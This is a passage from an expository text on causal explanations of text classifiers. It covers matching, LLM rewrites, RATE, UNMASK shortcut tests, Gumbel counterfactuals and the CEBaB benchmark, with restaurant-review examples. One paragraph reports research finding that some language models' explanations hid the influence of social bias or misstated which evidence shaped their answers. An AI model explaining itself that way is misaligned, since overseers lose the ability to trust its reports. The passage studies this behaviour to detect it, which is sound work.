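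Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, applied this approach to 50,000 film reviews. They estimated the effect of the word "love" on a review's sentiment label, rather than on the score of a fixed classifier. One part of their network predicts the label and another predicts α, both from the same language model's encoding of the text. Reviews that contain "love" are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive, but they estimated the word's effect at only 2.9 points.

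Frees and Pollack had no true value to compare with this estimate, so they also created data with a known effect. They put an unrelated word, such as "artichoke", at the start of some reviews and changed labels at random until the word had an effect of 25 or 50 points in either direction. With the training scheme later used for "love", the best version of the network missed by 5 to 13 points on average, which is more than the whole estimate for "love". The errors might be smaller for small effects, but they did not test any. The results also depended heavily on the design of the network. Under another training scheme, replacing one linear layer with a deeper one reduced the estimate for a true effect of 50 points to 3.

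The approach needs a label only for the attribute under study, but the analyst must be able to separate that attribute from the rest of the text. Frees and Pollack studied a single word, which is easy to separate. They added it to reviews that lacked it and masked it in the others, so their method doesn't rely on existing texts alone. For service, an analyst would have to use labelled attributes as X instead of the remaining text. The overlap assumption fails first, and Frees and Pollack acknowledge that their film reviews violate it. Learning α directly avoids dividing by a tiny estimated probability, but it cannot supply the missing combinations of attribute and text. The correction applies only to the average, so the estimate for a single review is g(X, 1) − g(X, 0), the uncorrected difference between two predictions.

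### Matching on predicted attributes

In matching, the analyst looks at existing reviews that have the desired value of the attribute, here good service, and picks the one most similar to the original review in other respects. The estimate is the classifier's score for the match minus its score for the original. The pairs don't depend on the classifier, so the analyst can reuse them for any number of classifiers.

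Candidate texts need a label for the attribute under study, however "similar" is defined. Abraham and colleagues' version, *Approx* (for "approximate counterfactuals"), uses classifiers to predict attribute labels and picks a random real review whose labels match those of the missing counterfactual text.

For the lobster review, the counterfactual would have good food, good service and good decor. Two reviews in the table fit:

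- The pizza review scores 1.0, so the estimate is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is correct.
- The review with the shocking prices scores 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. This match differs from the lobster review in an attribute that nobody labelled.

If complaints about prices were equally common in good-service and bad-service reviews, such errors would cancel over many matches. But if expensive restaurants have better waiters, complaints about prices will be more common in good-service reviews, and the estimate will be too low however many reviews the analyst matches.

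A wrong label can cause a larger error. Suppose the food classifier labels the food in the disappointing lobster review as good because the review contains the word "excellent". That review now looks like an exact match. It scores 0.5, so the estimate is −0.2, and good service appears to lower the score. The estimate is the same if the classifier mistakenly labels the food in the original review as bad, because the lobster review is then the only exact match.

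Matching texts for Approx also become scarce quickly as the number of attributes grows. In Toker and colleagues' simulated interviews with nurses, the seven attributes besides the predicted outcome have 3,456 possible combinations, but each dataset has only about 500 texts for the explanation methods. The researchers therefore allowed one mismatch when no exact match existed.

Requiring all other attributes to match also changes which effect is estimated. In the equations behind those interviews, a nurse's race influences her license, department and seniority. Matching on all three holds these mediators fixed, so it targets the direct effect of race. The reference effect in the simulation also includes the changes that pass through the mediators.

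Toker and colleagues introduced *ConVecs*, which matches texts by similarity instead of requiring exact agreement. For each attribute, a classifier returns a probability for every value. ConVecs joins these probabilities into one vector per text and picks the candidates whose vectors have the highest *cosine similarity* to the review's. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of corresponding entries divided by the product of the two vectors' Euclidean lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

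Suppose the food classifier gives a lukewarm review a 55 percent probability of good food, and gives two candidates 95 percent and 45 percent. All three texts have a 90 percent probability of good decor. Approx would accept the 95 percent candidate, because the classifier labels both it and the review "good" for food, and would reject the 45 percent candidate. ConVecs would rank the 45 percent candidate higher, because its similarity to the review is 0.99, compared with 0.90 for the other candidate.

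That preference makes sense only if 55 percent means the food was middling. It may instead mean that the classifier could not interpret the sentence, and a text with an equally confusing sentence is not necessarily a good match. ConVecs also weights all attributes equally, so a mismatch in decor, which our classifier ignores, counts as much as a mismatch in food.

### Matching on embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers with which a language model represents a text. Embedding matching picks the candidates whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to the review's list. It needs no labels for food or decor, but it assumes that texts with similar embeddings have similar confounders. Researchers have tried three kinds of embedding:

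- General-purpose sentence embeddings come from models that other researchers trained to give texts of similar meaning similar lists.
- Pre-trained embeddings come from language models such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, without further training for the comparison of texts.
- Task-tuned embeddings come from a model trained to predict the label of interest, such as the star rating.

Matching on similar wording is an unreliable way to control for confounders. The disappointing lobster review contains every word of the seven-word original except "rude", while the pizza review shares only "and". A method that counted shared words would choose the disappointing lobster review and estimate the effect as −0.2, although the pizza review gives the correct answer. Embeddings capture more than shared words, but a general-purpose embedding is not trained to treat "disappointing" as more important than "lobster".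 Dish, length and tone all contribute to the similarity, whether or not they affect the score.

Task-tuned embeddings reduce this problem, because training on star ratings emphasizes the differences that matter for ratings. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is why task-tuned embeddings were the most accurate method in their tests. But if an embedding kept only the predicted rating, the nearest neighbor of the lobster review would be a text with the same rating, and the estimated effect would be close to zero. A task-tuned embedding is useful only if it still separates a four-star review with a rude waiter from a four-star review with a mediocre dessert.

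Matching reviews on the diners' actual star ratings would cause the same problem. Gat and colleagues point out that the rating must not be held fixed, because it depends on both service and food. A diner who praises the waiter but gives only four stars probably disliked something else.

They also tried *propensity matching*, a common method in medicine, which here pairs texts with similar estimated probabilities of having the attribute. It did no better than picking candidates at random, because of the same overlap problem. A classifier that estimates the probability of good service will give a text containing "rude waiter" a value near 0 and nearly all the candidates a value near 1.

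### A matching space trained from a causal graph

Gat and colleagues trained an embedding for matching instead of using an existing one. Their method uses a language model to write training examples, but not to explain new reviews.

Matching starts from a causal graph, which determines the *adjustment set*, the attributes that a match must share with the original text. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, this set must not contain any consequence of the attribute under study, and it must block every path between that attribute and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the attribute. In the graph for restaurant reviews, an unobserved state of the world influences food, service, decor and noise, so an analyst estimating the effect of service must hold food, decor and noise fixed.

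For each training review and each change of the attribute, they collect four sets of texts. Their own toy examples for the lobster review show what each set contains:

| Set | How they obtain it | Toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | ChatGPT changes only the service | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. |
| Valid matches | Real reviews with the same food, decor and noise | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. |
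| Wrong edits | ChatGPT changes a different attribute | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. |
| Wrong matches | Real reviews that differ in food, decor or noise | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. |

The researchers use attribute classifiers to sort the real reviews into valid and wrong matches. They also use the classifiers to discard any ChatGPT counterfactual in which food, decor or noise seems to have changed along with the service.

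Training then brings some texts closer to the original and pushes others away. For a review x, a set P that should be close and a set N that should be farther away, the loss is:

L(x, P, N) = −log [ Σ_P exp(s/τ) / (Σ_P exp(s/τ) + Σ_N exp(s/τ)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between x and each text in the set, and τ is a constant, which they set to 0.1. If P and N contain one text each, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02.

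The full objective adds six such terms, which together favor placing counterfactuals closest to the original, followed by valid matches, wrong edits and wrong matches. Counterfactuals rank above valid matches because they also keep the writer's style and length. This matters most for an individual effect, which by definition holds style fixed. For an average effect, if style is unrelated to service, matching on style only reduces noise. The wrong edits address the weakness of ordinary embeddings. They share most of their words with the original, so the model has to learn that a small change in wording can matter a lot.

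A different graph would produce different training sets. If slow waiters let the food go cold, food is a mediator, and an analyst who wants the total effect must remove it from the adjustment set. The review of the disappointing lobster then becomes a valid match for the original. This match works for an average over many reviews, but it represents this particular diner poorly, because their lobster was excellent even with a rude waiter. The analyst would also need to train a new embedding, since each embedding serves a single attribute.

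After training, the method only has to embed a review and search the candidates to explain it. In the researchers' 2023 timings, this took 0.27 seconds for 100 reviews, while having ChatGPT rewrite them took about four minutes. Training requires labels for the attributes in the adjustment set, but labels predicted by ChatGPT worked as well as human ones.

The contribution of the elaborate objective is less clear. With about 730 real reviews available for matching, Gat and colleagues found that leaving out any one of the four sets barely changed the error, which stayed between 0.65 and 0.67. When they added wrong edits to the candidates, the error rose to 0.70 for the full method and to 0.83 for a version trained without wrong edits. When they instead added human-written counterfactuals, the full method's error fell to 0.13. So the main limit was the supply of good candidates rather than the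 ability to recognize them, and the first assumption to fail is that a good match exists.

### The number of matches

An analyst can average the scores of the K most similar candidates instead of using only the best one. If the matches' errors are independent and average zero, the typical error of the mean shrinks with the square root of K, so averaging four matches halves it. But each added match is less similar to the original than the one before.

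Gat and colleagues found this trade-off with their learned embedding. The error fell until K reached about 20, then rose, but it stayed below the error of a single match until after K = 100. They used K = 10 in their main comparison, and Toker and colleagues used K = 3. The best K depends on how many good candidates there are. In our table, averaging the two exact matches gives an estimate of 0.2, which is closer to the truth than the worse match's estimate but not as close as the better one's.

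With a very large K, matching becomes CONEXP. If we match the lobster review with all four good-service reviews, the estimate is their mean score minus the lobster review's score, 0.825 − 0.7 = 0.125. Doing the same for all four bad-service reviews and averaging the results gives 0.5, the CONEXP estimate. Averaging over more matches reduces noise, but it also gradually removes the control for confounders.

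### What attribute classifiers can confuse

Approx, ConVecs and the learned embedding all depend on attribute classifiers, which can learn the same correlations as the model being explained. If a food classifier rates the food higher when a review mentions a friendly waiter, its errors will depend on service, the attribute whose effect the analyst wants to estimate.

Suppose, for the original classifier without the price penalty, that food and service agree in 80 percent of reviews, split evenly between good and bad. The food classifier is always right when the two agree but wrong in one in five reviews when they disagree. Its overall accuracy is 96 percent, but the estimate is too low for reviews that praise the food and complain about the service. Four in five of these reviews get the correct food label, and their matches give an estimate of about 0.28. The rest are labeled "bad food",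 so they are matched to reviews with bad food and good service, which give an estimate of −0.2. The average for these reviews is 0.18 instead of 0.3.

Reviews that complain about both food and service still get the correct estimate of 0.3. Because they are four times as common, the average over all complaining reviews is about 0.28, so the problem is hard to notice in the average. It mainly affects reviews in which the attributes disagree, such as the lobster review.

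The same confusion can spoil the training of the learned embedding. When ChatGPT turns the rude waiter into a friendly one, the food classifier may wrongly indicate that the food has changed too, and the filter will discard a valid counterfactual. In job applications, if a classifier inferred gender partly from occupation, an analyst using it to match on gender would be matching partly on occupation. Analysts can check for this problem by using human labels to measure each attribute classifier's accuracy separately on texts where the attributes disagree.

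## Estimates from texts rewritten by language models

Matching fails when nobody has written a suitable review, but a language model can write one. The analyst asks it to replace the bad service in the lobster review with good service, then runs the classifier on both versions. The estimate no longer depends on finding a suitable existing review, but its accuracy now depends on what else the language model changed.

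### What the prompt has to specify

Gat and colleagues, who also used rewrites to train their matching space, derive the prompt from a causal graph. The prompt names the attribute and its new value, and lists the confounders that the language model must keep fixed. For a direct effect, the list also includes the mediators. For the total effect, the prompt can instead mention that changing the attribute might affect the mediators.

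In one example, a patient writes to an online doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a weakened sense of taste, and a classifier estimates the likelihood of several diseases from the message. In the causal graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, and another causes the sore throat. A severe cough can also cause a sore throat. To estimate the effect of the cough, the analyst must therefore hold the loss of taste fixed but not the sore throat, which is a mediator.

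| Effect wanted | Instructions to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Direct | Make the cough weaker. Keep the loss of taste and the sore throat fixed. |
| Total | Make the cough weaker. Keep the loss of taste fixed. A cough could affect the sore throat. |

Gat and colleagues show two rewrites for each prompt. Both direct-effect rewrites repeat the sentences about throat and taste word for word. One total-effect rewrite reduces the sore throat to "a slight soreness", and the other barely changes it.

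Such variation is appropriate, since a milder cough would spare some patients the sore throat and not others. But the language model may get the proportions wrong. Suppose 40 percent of these patients would still have a sore throat with a mild cough, but the model keeps it in 80 percent of its rewrites. If the classifier gives the throat disease a probability of 0.6 with a sore throat and 0.2 without, the mean probability across the rewrites is 0.52 instead of 0.36. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting the rewrites to correct this. Here, the weights would be 0.5 for rewrites that keep the sore throat and 3 for the rest. The 40 percent figure would have to come from medical data.

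The analyst computes the individual effect as in matching, with the rewrite in place of the match. For the average effect of good rather than bad service, Gat and colleagues combine three kinds of pairs:

- A review that complains about the service, paired with a rewrite that praises it.
- A review that praises the service, paired with a rewrite that complains about it.
- Two rewrites of a review that doesn't mention the service, one with praise and one with a complaint.

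### Unintended changes

This is one of the total-effect rewrites of the patient's message, next to the original:

| Part of the message | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | "my cough has become quite severe" | "a mild cough" |
| Transition | "Along with this" | "Despite the mildness of the cough" |
| Throat | "makes swallowing a bit painful" | "makes swallowing a bit painful, though not severely so" |
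| Taste | "Another strange thing I've noticed is" | "What's more peculiar is" |

GPT-4 was instructed to make the first change and allowed to make the third, but it made the other two unprompted. "Despite" suggests that the cough doesn't explain the sore throat, and "What's more peculiar" puts more emphasis on the loss of taste, which was supposed to stay fixed. Either phrase might affect a classifier's prediction. The rewrite also omits that the patient's cough was getting worse. Comparing lengths would not reveal any of these changes, because the original has 76 words and the rewrite 77. People can easily miss small changes too. Gat and colleagues present this rewrite as a case where GPT-4 left the sore throat unchanged, although the rewrite adds "though not severely so".

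The problem is harder when an attribute affects the writer's whole style. For another dataset, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a tweet about feminism in the voice of a teenage girl, and then change only her job, to farmer. "OMG, like" became "Gosh", and "stepmom" became "ma". If farmers write this way, the new vocabulary is part of the total effect of the job. If not, comparing the two tweets measures how the classifier responds to GPT-4's stereotype of a farmer.

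Language models tend to correct spelling and smooth out sentences, whatever they are asked to change. Suppose a rewriter always polishes the text in this way, and the original classifier, in which good service adds 0.3 to the score, now also adds 0.1 if the review is polished. A review that complains about both food and service scores 0.2. Its rewrite with good service scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the estimated effect of good service is 0.4 instead of 0.3.

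For reviews that praise the service, the bias has the opposite sign. The rewrite is the version with bad service, so polishing raises the lower of the two scores and reduces the estimate to 0.2. The two errors cancel on average if complaints and praise are equally common. If 80 percent of the reviews are complaints, the average estimate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36.

Averaging over several rewrites of each text, as Gat and colleagues recommend, doesn't help here because the language model polishes every rewrite. Their theorem on order-faithfulness also assumes that the errors average zero, but they don't, because polish raises the classifier's prediction by a constant amount.

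### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues designed RATE for this problem. Instead of comparing a rewrite with the original, they compare it with a rewrite of that rewrite. For a review that complains about the service, the method has three steps:

1. Ask the language model to make the service good.
2. Ask it to make the service in the new text bad again.
3. Subtract the classifier's score for the second rewrite from its score for the first.

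If a review praises the service, the first rewrite changes the praise to criticism and the second changes it back to praise. The analyst then subtracts the first rewrite's score from the second's. In both cases, the analyst doesn't use the original's score and compares only the two rewrites, both of which the language model has polished.

To see when this works, suppose the score is a sum a(service, content) + b(style), where "content" covers everything that the rewriter leaves alone. Let ξ₀, ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the styles of the original, the first rewrite and the second. For a review that complains about the service:

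- original = a(bad, content) + b(ξ₀)
- first rewrite = a(good, content) + b(ξ₁)
- second rewrite = a(bad, content) + b(ξ₂)

Subtracting gives:

- first rewrite − original = effect + b(ξ₁) − b(ξ₀)
- first rewrite − second rewrite = effect + b(ξ₁) − b(ξ₂)

The error in the last line averages to zero if the styles of the first and second rewrites add the same amount to the score on average, even if the styles differ in every pair.

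The table applies both comparisons to the review that scores 0.2, with four invented rewriters. The true effect is 0.3 throughout.

| What the rewriter does | First rewrite | Second rewrite | First − original | First − second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishes the text once, adding 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Polishes further the second time, adding 0.15 in total | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
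| Adds 0.1 through style when praising, 0.04 when complaining | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Changes the food along with the service in one review in ten | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the comparison of two rewrites overcorrects but is still closer to the truth than the simple comparison. The third row could describe a language model that writes longer praise than complaints. This error has the same sign for reviews that start with good service, so averaging over both kinds of review doesn't remove it.

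The last row matters most when attributes are correlated. Good food and good service often go together in the texts a language model learned from, so a model asked to improve only the service may also describe the food more favorably. When asked to make the service bad again, it may make the food sound worse too. Rewriting twice corrects for the effect of rewriting itself, but not for these changes to correlated attributes. The analyst has to check for them separately, for example by comparing the food labels of the two rewrites.

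The derivation also assumes that style and service contribute separately. If good service adds 0.3 to the prediction for plain reviews but 0.4 for polished ones, comparing two rewrites gives 0.4, which is correct for polished reviews but not for the plain ones that diners wrote.

A single rewrite that leaves the service bad may be a poor control, because a language model asked to keep the service in a review bad may return the text almost unchanged, without the polish that the control needs. Requesting a real change both times makes the two texts more comparable, but it requires an extra rewrite per text, and the language model may lose a detail in that rewrite.

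### When the language model does not make the requested change

A rewrite can also miss its target. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested this with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question about a text, tried to revise the text so that its answer would change to a given target, and then answered the question again for the revised text. The six datasets included film reviews, financial tweets and school mathematics problems.

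Most of the revised texts produced the target answer, but the success rate varied widely. On the mathematics problems, it was in single digits for most models. In one problem, a box filled with jelly beans, brownies and gummy worms weighs 16 pounds. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had to revise the problem so that its answer became 25. The model raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26.

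These failure rates are for edits meant to change an answer to a target, so they don't carry over directly to edits that change an attribute. Rewriting a text to describe a waiter as friendly doesn't require predicting how a classifier will score the result. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

An analyst estimating an attribute's effect shouldn't ask the language model for a rewrite that changes the prediction, or discard pairs in which the prediction stayed the same. Suppose good service adds one star to the predicted rating for 30 percent of reviews and nothing for the rest. The average effect is 0.3 stars, but an analyst who kept only the pairs with a changed rating would report an effect of one star.

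Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that the conversation history affects the final answer. On the mathematics problems, the models reached the target far more often when their context still included the original question and the revision request. When a language model checks a rewrite, its context should therefore not include the rewrite's goal.

### Edited pairs as a test for shortcuts

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built such a blind check into a search for shortcuts, which are surface patterns that correlate with a label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. Their main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Hypotheses that contain a negation such as "never" contradict the premise unusually often, so a classifier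 might learn to predict contradiction from the negation alone.

To search for patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o examples from a sample of 5,000, without their labels. It proposed 625 patterns, each written as a one-line program that returns true or false for any sentence pair. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172 patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether each pattern was associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selected ten.

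Next they checked whether the classifiers wrongly predict "contradiction" more often when the hypothesis contains a negation, as a classifier that relies on negation should. All ten patterns passed this test for both BERT and RoBERTa. The result is only a correlation, because sentence pairs with a negation may also differ from others in many other ways.

Edited pairs provide the causal test. GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. An edit must pass two checks:

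- The pattern's program must return false.
- Another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without seeing the intended label, and its answer must match.

If an edit fails, GPT-4o receives feedback along with its earlier attempts and tries again, up to a fixed limit. For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava compute how much the classifier's probability for the pattern's label changes. They count a pattern as a shortcut if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

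By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The table shows five of the patterns, with changes averaged over three training runs.

| Pattern | Label | Edited pairs | Change in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | implies | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neither | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
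| Negation in the hypothesis | contradicts | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradicts | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradicts | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

Of the ten patterns, the last has the strongest association with its label, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The evidence for this is weak. The average drop is larger than for the pattern above it, which passed the test for BERT, but there were only 27 pairs. They calculated that a test of that size had a 34 percent chance of detecting such an effect. The results for RoBERTa are more convincing, because its probabilities changed by less than 3 points for three patterns that affected BERT.

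A graduate-level reviewer also checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a dataset of toxic online comments. The edits had removed the pattern in 98 cases and preserved the correct label in 94. On MNLI, they preserved the label in 45 of 50 cases. With a sample this small, the true rate of failure to preserve the label on MNLI could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent.

Even a few wrong labels can distort the estimate. If an edit turns a contradiction into a pair of unrelated sentences, a good classifier should lower the probability of "contradiction". If this happened in one pair in ten and the probability fell by 80 points each time, the average would fall by 8 points without any shortcut, about as much as for negation. The actual distortion is probably smaller, because the five failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". RoBERTa classified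 the same edited pairs, so wrong labels should have affected its predictions too.

A clumsy edit could have a similar effect. The original sentence pairs contain the pattern and have the label associated with it, so the classifier usually gives that label a high probability before the edit. Almost any disruption can then lower that probability, including the rarer synonyms that may be needed to replace shared words. Rewriting the text again to restore the pattern, as in RATE, would help separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of editing.

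Correlated patterns also make it hard to isolate each pattern's effect. When a sentence pair contains several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them together, and each one that disappears is credited with the whole change in the prediction. Three of the patterns are different measures of shared words, so their effects overlap heavily. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the measured change as an upper limit on each pattern's own contribution, but this holds only if the other patterns removed with it push the prediction in the same direction. For the toxic comments, they also tried removing one pattern at a time. Joint removal had indicated that BERT relied on all ten patterns, but only nine passed this stricter test.

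As a control, they applied the method to BERT classifiers that judge whether film reviews are positive. Words such as "excellent" were strongly associated with positive labels, but removing them changed the probability by less than one point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested counted as a shortcut. However, each edit had to keep the review positive, so GPT-4o had to leave or add other praise. The test therefore shows only that the classifiers responded about equally to the praise in the edited reviews, not that they ignore "excellent".

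### What each kind of check can miss

A program gives the same answer every time, but it detects only what its author listed. The program for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so an edit that swaps one for the other would pass, even though the prompt forbids such substitutions.

A language model can recognize other wordings, but it makes more mistakes on conditions with several parts. Ravuru and Srivastava compared Qwen3-32B with programs on ten simple patterns. The model and the programs agreed in 94 percent of cases overall, but in only 85 percent when a pattern combined two conditions or included a negation.

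Judging the correct label is harder. On 1,350 sentence pairs from a dataset chosen for disagreement among human readers, Qwen3-32B accepted 73 percent of correct labels and rejected 84 percent of wrong ones. If a third of the edits submitted to such a judge had changed the label, about one in ten of the edits it accepted would still be wrong. The judge would also discard more than a quarter of the good edits. If those discarded good edits come mostly from ambiguous sentences, the estimate describes the effect only for texts that are easy to edit and judge.

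Using a language model to label rewrites can also change how often each label appears. In the tweet dataset of Gat and colleagues, GPT-4 labelled 64.8 percent of the tweets as neutral, compared with 25.5 percent in the original human labels. They attribute this to GPT-4's tendency to choose "neutral", but the rewriting may also have made some opinions milder. People would have to read a sample of the tweets to distinguish these explanations.

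Ravuru and Srivastava spent about $7 on GPT-4o's edits for the MNLI test and $0.23 on the automatic label checks, and they reused the pairs for both classifiers. They could have afforded a second rewrite of every text, so money is not the main obstacle to better checks. Human reading is slower, but it is the only one of these checks that can catch a change nobody thought to list.

### Comparing effects with stated reasons

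Rewritten texts can also show whether a language model explains its answers accurately. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to change one attribute of a question at a time, such as a person's gender, and measured the attribute's effect by the change in the first model's answers. They then checked whether the attributes with larger effects were the ones the first model's explanations presented as important.

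Suppose changing a job applicant's gender shifts the probability of a recommendation by 30 percentage points, and changing their experience shifts it by 5. If the explanations usually mention experience and almost never gender, they misrepresent what determined the answers.

A few rewrites of a single question give a noisy estimate, so Matton and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which combines information from many questions and pulls extreme estimates for individual questions towards the general pattern. They found that some explanations concealed the influence of social bias on questions designed to reveal it. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

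This comparison depends on the quality of the rewrites. If the second model also makes the applicant sound less confident when it changes the gender, the measured effect of gender includes the effect of confidence. An explanation that leaves out gender could then look inaccurate even if gender had no effect on the prediction.

### Counterfactuals from a model's own noise

Every method so far uses a language model to predict how someone else's text might have differed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, ask what a language model would have written if someone had altered the model. Here they can carry out all three of Pearl's steps because, once they specify how the model samples its words, they know the equations that produce the text.

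A language model gives every possible next word a score. One way to choose a word at random is to add a separate random number to each score and pick the word with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, this method chooses each word with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

Suppose the model is completing "The waiter was":

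| Word | Score | Noise | Total | Score after the change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| slow | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| friendly | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The original model generates "rude". After a change to its internal workings, it generates "friendly" from the same noise. Sampling afresh from the changed model would use new noise and produce an unrelated text rather than a counterfactual version of the original.

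For an existing text, we don't know the noise values, but we do know that each word had the highest total at its position. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore draw random noise values that are consistent with the text and run the changed model with them. Different draws can give different counterfactual texts.

They used this method to study the side effects of editing a model. Edits meant to change only how the model handles gender also altered unrelated parts of its texts. A model prompted to rewrite a text could introduce such changes itself, but this method keeps the noise the same, so the changes come from the edit to the model.

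The method's noise represents a language model's random choices, not the diner and the evening behind the original text, so it doesn't recover the missing lobster review. The method also assumes Gumbel sampling, and no data can test that assumption, because other ways of sampling can give every text the same probability as Gumbel sampling does and still produce different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore justify the Gumbel version by its simplicity and its long use in models of human choice.

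## Tests against human-written counterfactuals

Researchers can test estimators by paying people to write the missing counterfactual texts. Abraham and colleagues did this for restaurant reviews when they built the CEBaB dataset, which later researchers have used to compare matching, erasure and rewriting.

### Building the dataset

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to change one of four attributes: food, service, ambiance or noise. They had to make the diner's opinion of that attribute positive, make it negative or hide it, without changing anything else. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts, between six and seven for each original.

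Five workers then labelled every attribute in every text as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label counts if at least three of the five agree. By this standard, 99 percent of the edits succeeded, and 88 percent of the texts have an agreed star rating.

The tests use *edit pairs*, which are two versions of the same original text whose labels differ in exactly one attribute. Both versions can be edits. For example, one editor might turn the lobster review into "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" and another into "Excellent decor, but rude waiter". This pair shows the effect of removing a complaint about the food, even though the original review contains no such complaint.

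All texts from one original form a family, and each family belongs entirely to the training, development or test data. The full training set has 11,728 texts, and a restricted version has 1,755, one from each family. The test set has 1,688 texts. A method trained on whole families could learn the effect of an edit by comparing texts that differ only in that edit, which ordinary collections of reviews do not allow. Abraham and colleagues therefore used only the restricted version in their comparison.

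### Three ways to measure the error

For each edit pair, the reference effect is the classifier's output for the second text minus its output for the first. The explanation method receives only the first text and, in some cases, the requested change. The *ICaCE error* is the average distance between its estimates and the reference effects over N pairs:

ICaCE error = (1/N) × Σ Dist(f(x′) − f(x), estimate for x)

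Abraham and colleagues use three distances. In the three-label example, the effect of good service for the lobster review was (0.2, 0.1, −0.3). Suppose a method estimates it as (0.3, 0, −0.3).

- The *L2 distance* is the length of the difference between the two lists: √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) = 0.141.
- The *cosine distance* is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it ignores size and compares only direction: 1 − 0.15 / √(0.14 × 0.18) = 0.055.
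- The *norm difference* compares only the lengths of the two lists: √0.18 − √0.14 = 0.050.

Three other estimates for the same review show how far the distances can disagree:

| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true effect: (0.1, 0.05, −0.15) | 0.187 | 0 | 0.187 |
| The true effect reversed: (−0.2, −0.1, 0.3) | 0.748 | 2 | 0 |
| No effect: (0, 0, 0) | 0.374 | undefined | 0.374 |

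The reversed estimate gets a perfect norm difference, even though it wrongly implies that better service lowers the restaurant's rating. The last row helps in interpreting the results below, because a method with no information about the direction of an effect gets a lower L2 error by estimating zero than by guessing the direction.

### Effects on people and on BERT

The edits also let us compare how attributes affect human ratings with how they affect a classifier. The table gives the average change in stars, calculated for BERT from its most probable rating.

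| Attribute | Complaint to praise: people | BERT | Complaint to no opinion: people | BERT | Praise to no opinion: people | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Changing a complaint to praise shifts both people's ratings and BERT's predictions most when it concerns food, followed by service, ambiance and noise. BERT learned this order from ordinary reviews, without training on groups of edited versions of the same review. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model has captured the real-world effects.

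The effect sizes are harder to interpret. Each human average covers different edit pairs, so the averages for the two steps don't sum to the average for the direct change, either for service or for the other attributes in the table. Removing a complaint and then adding praise raises human ratings by 0.23 to 0.55 stars more than replacing the complaint with praise directly. For BERT, the difference is at most 0.08 stars. BERT's larger response to better service is therefore weak evidence that it gives service too much weight.

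The similarity between people and BERT also makes it harder to tell whether an explanation describes the classifier or the people. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) used the average change in human ratings as the estimate for every review, which requires no access to BERT. This estimate had an L2 error of 0.81, a cosine distance of 0.69 and a norm difference of 0.62. The average change in BERT's own output, measured on the same training edits, performed about the same, with errors of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.64.

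### The first comparison of methods

Abraham and colleagues tested three methods that use only labels and outputs: Approx, the S-Learner and CONEXP. Four others use the classifier's internal encoding:

- *TCAV* measures how the output changes when the encoding moves slightly in the direction associated with an attribute.
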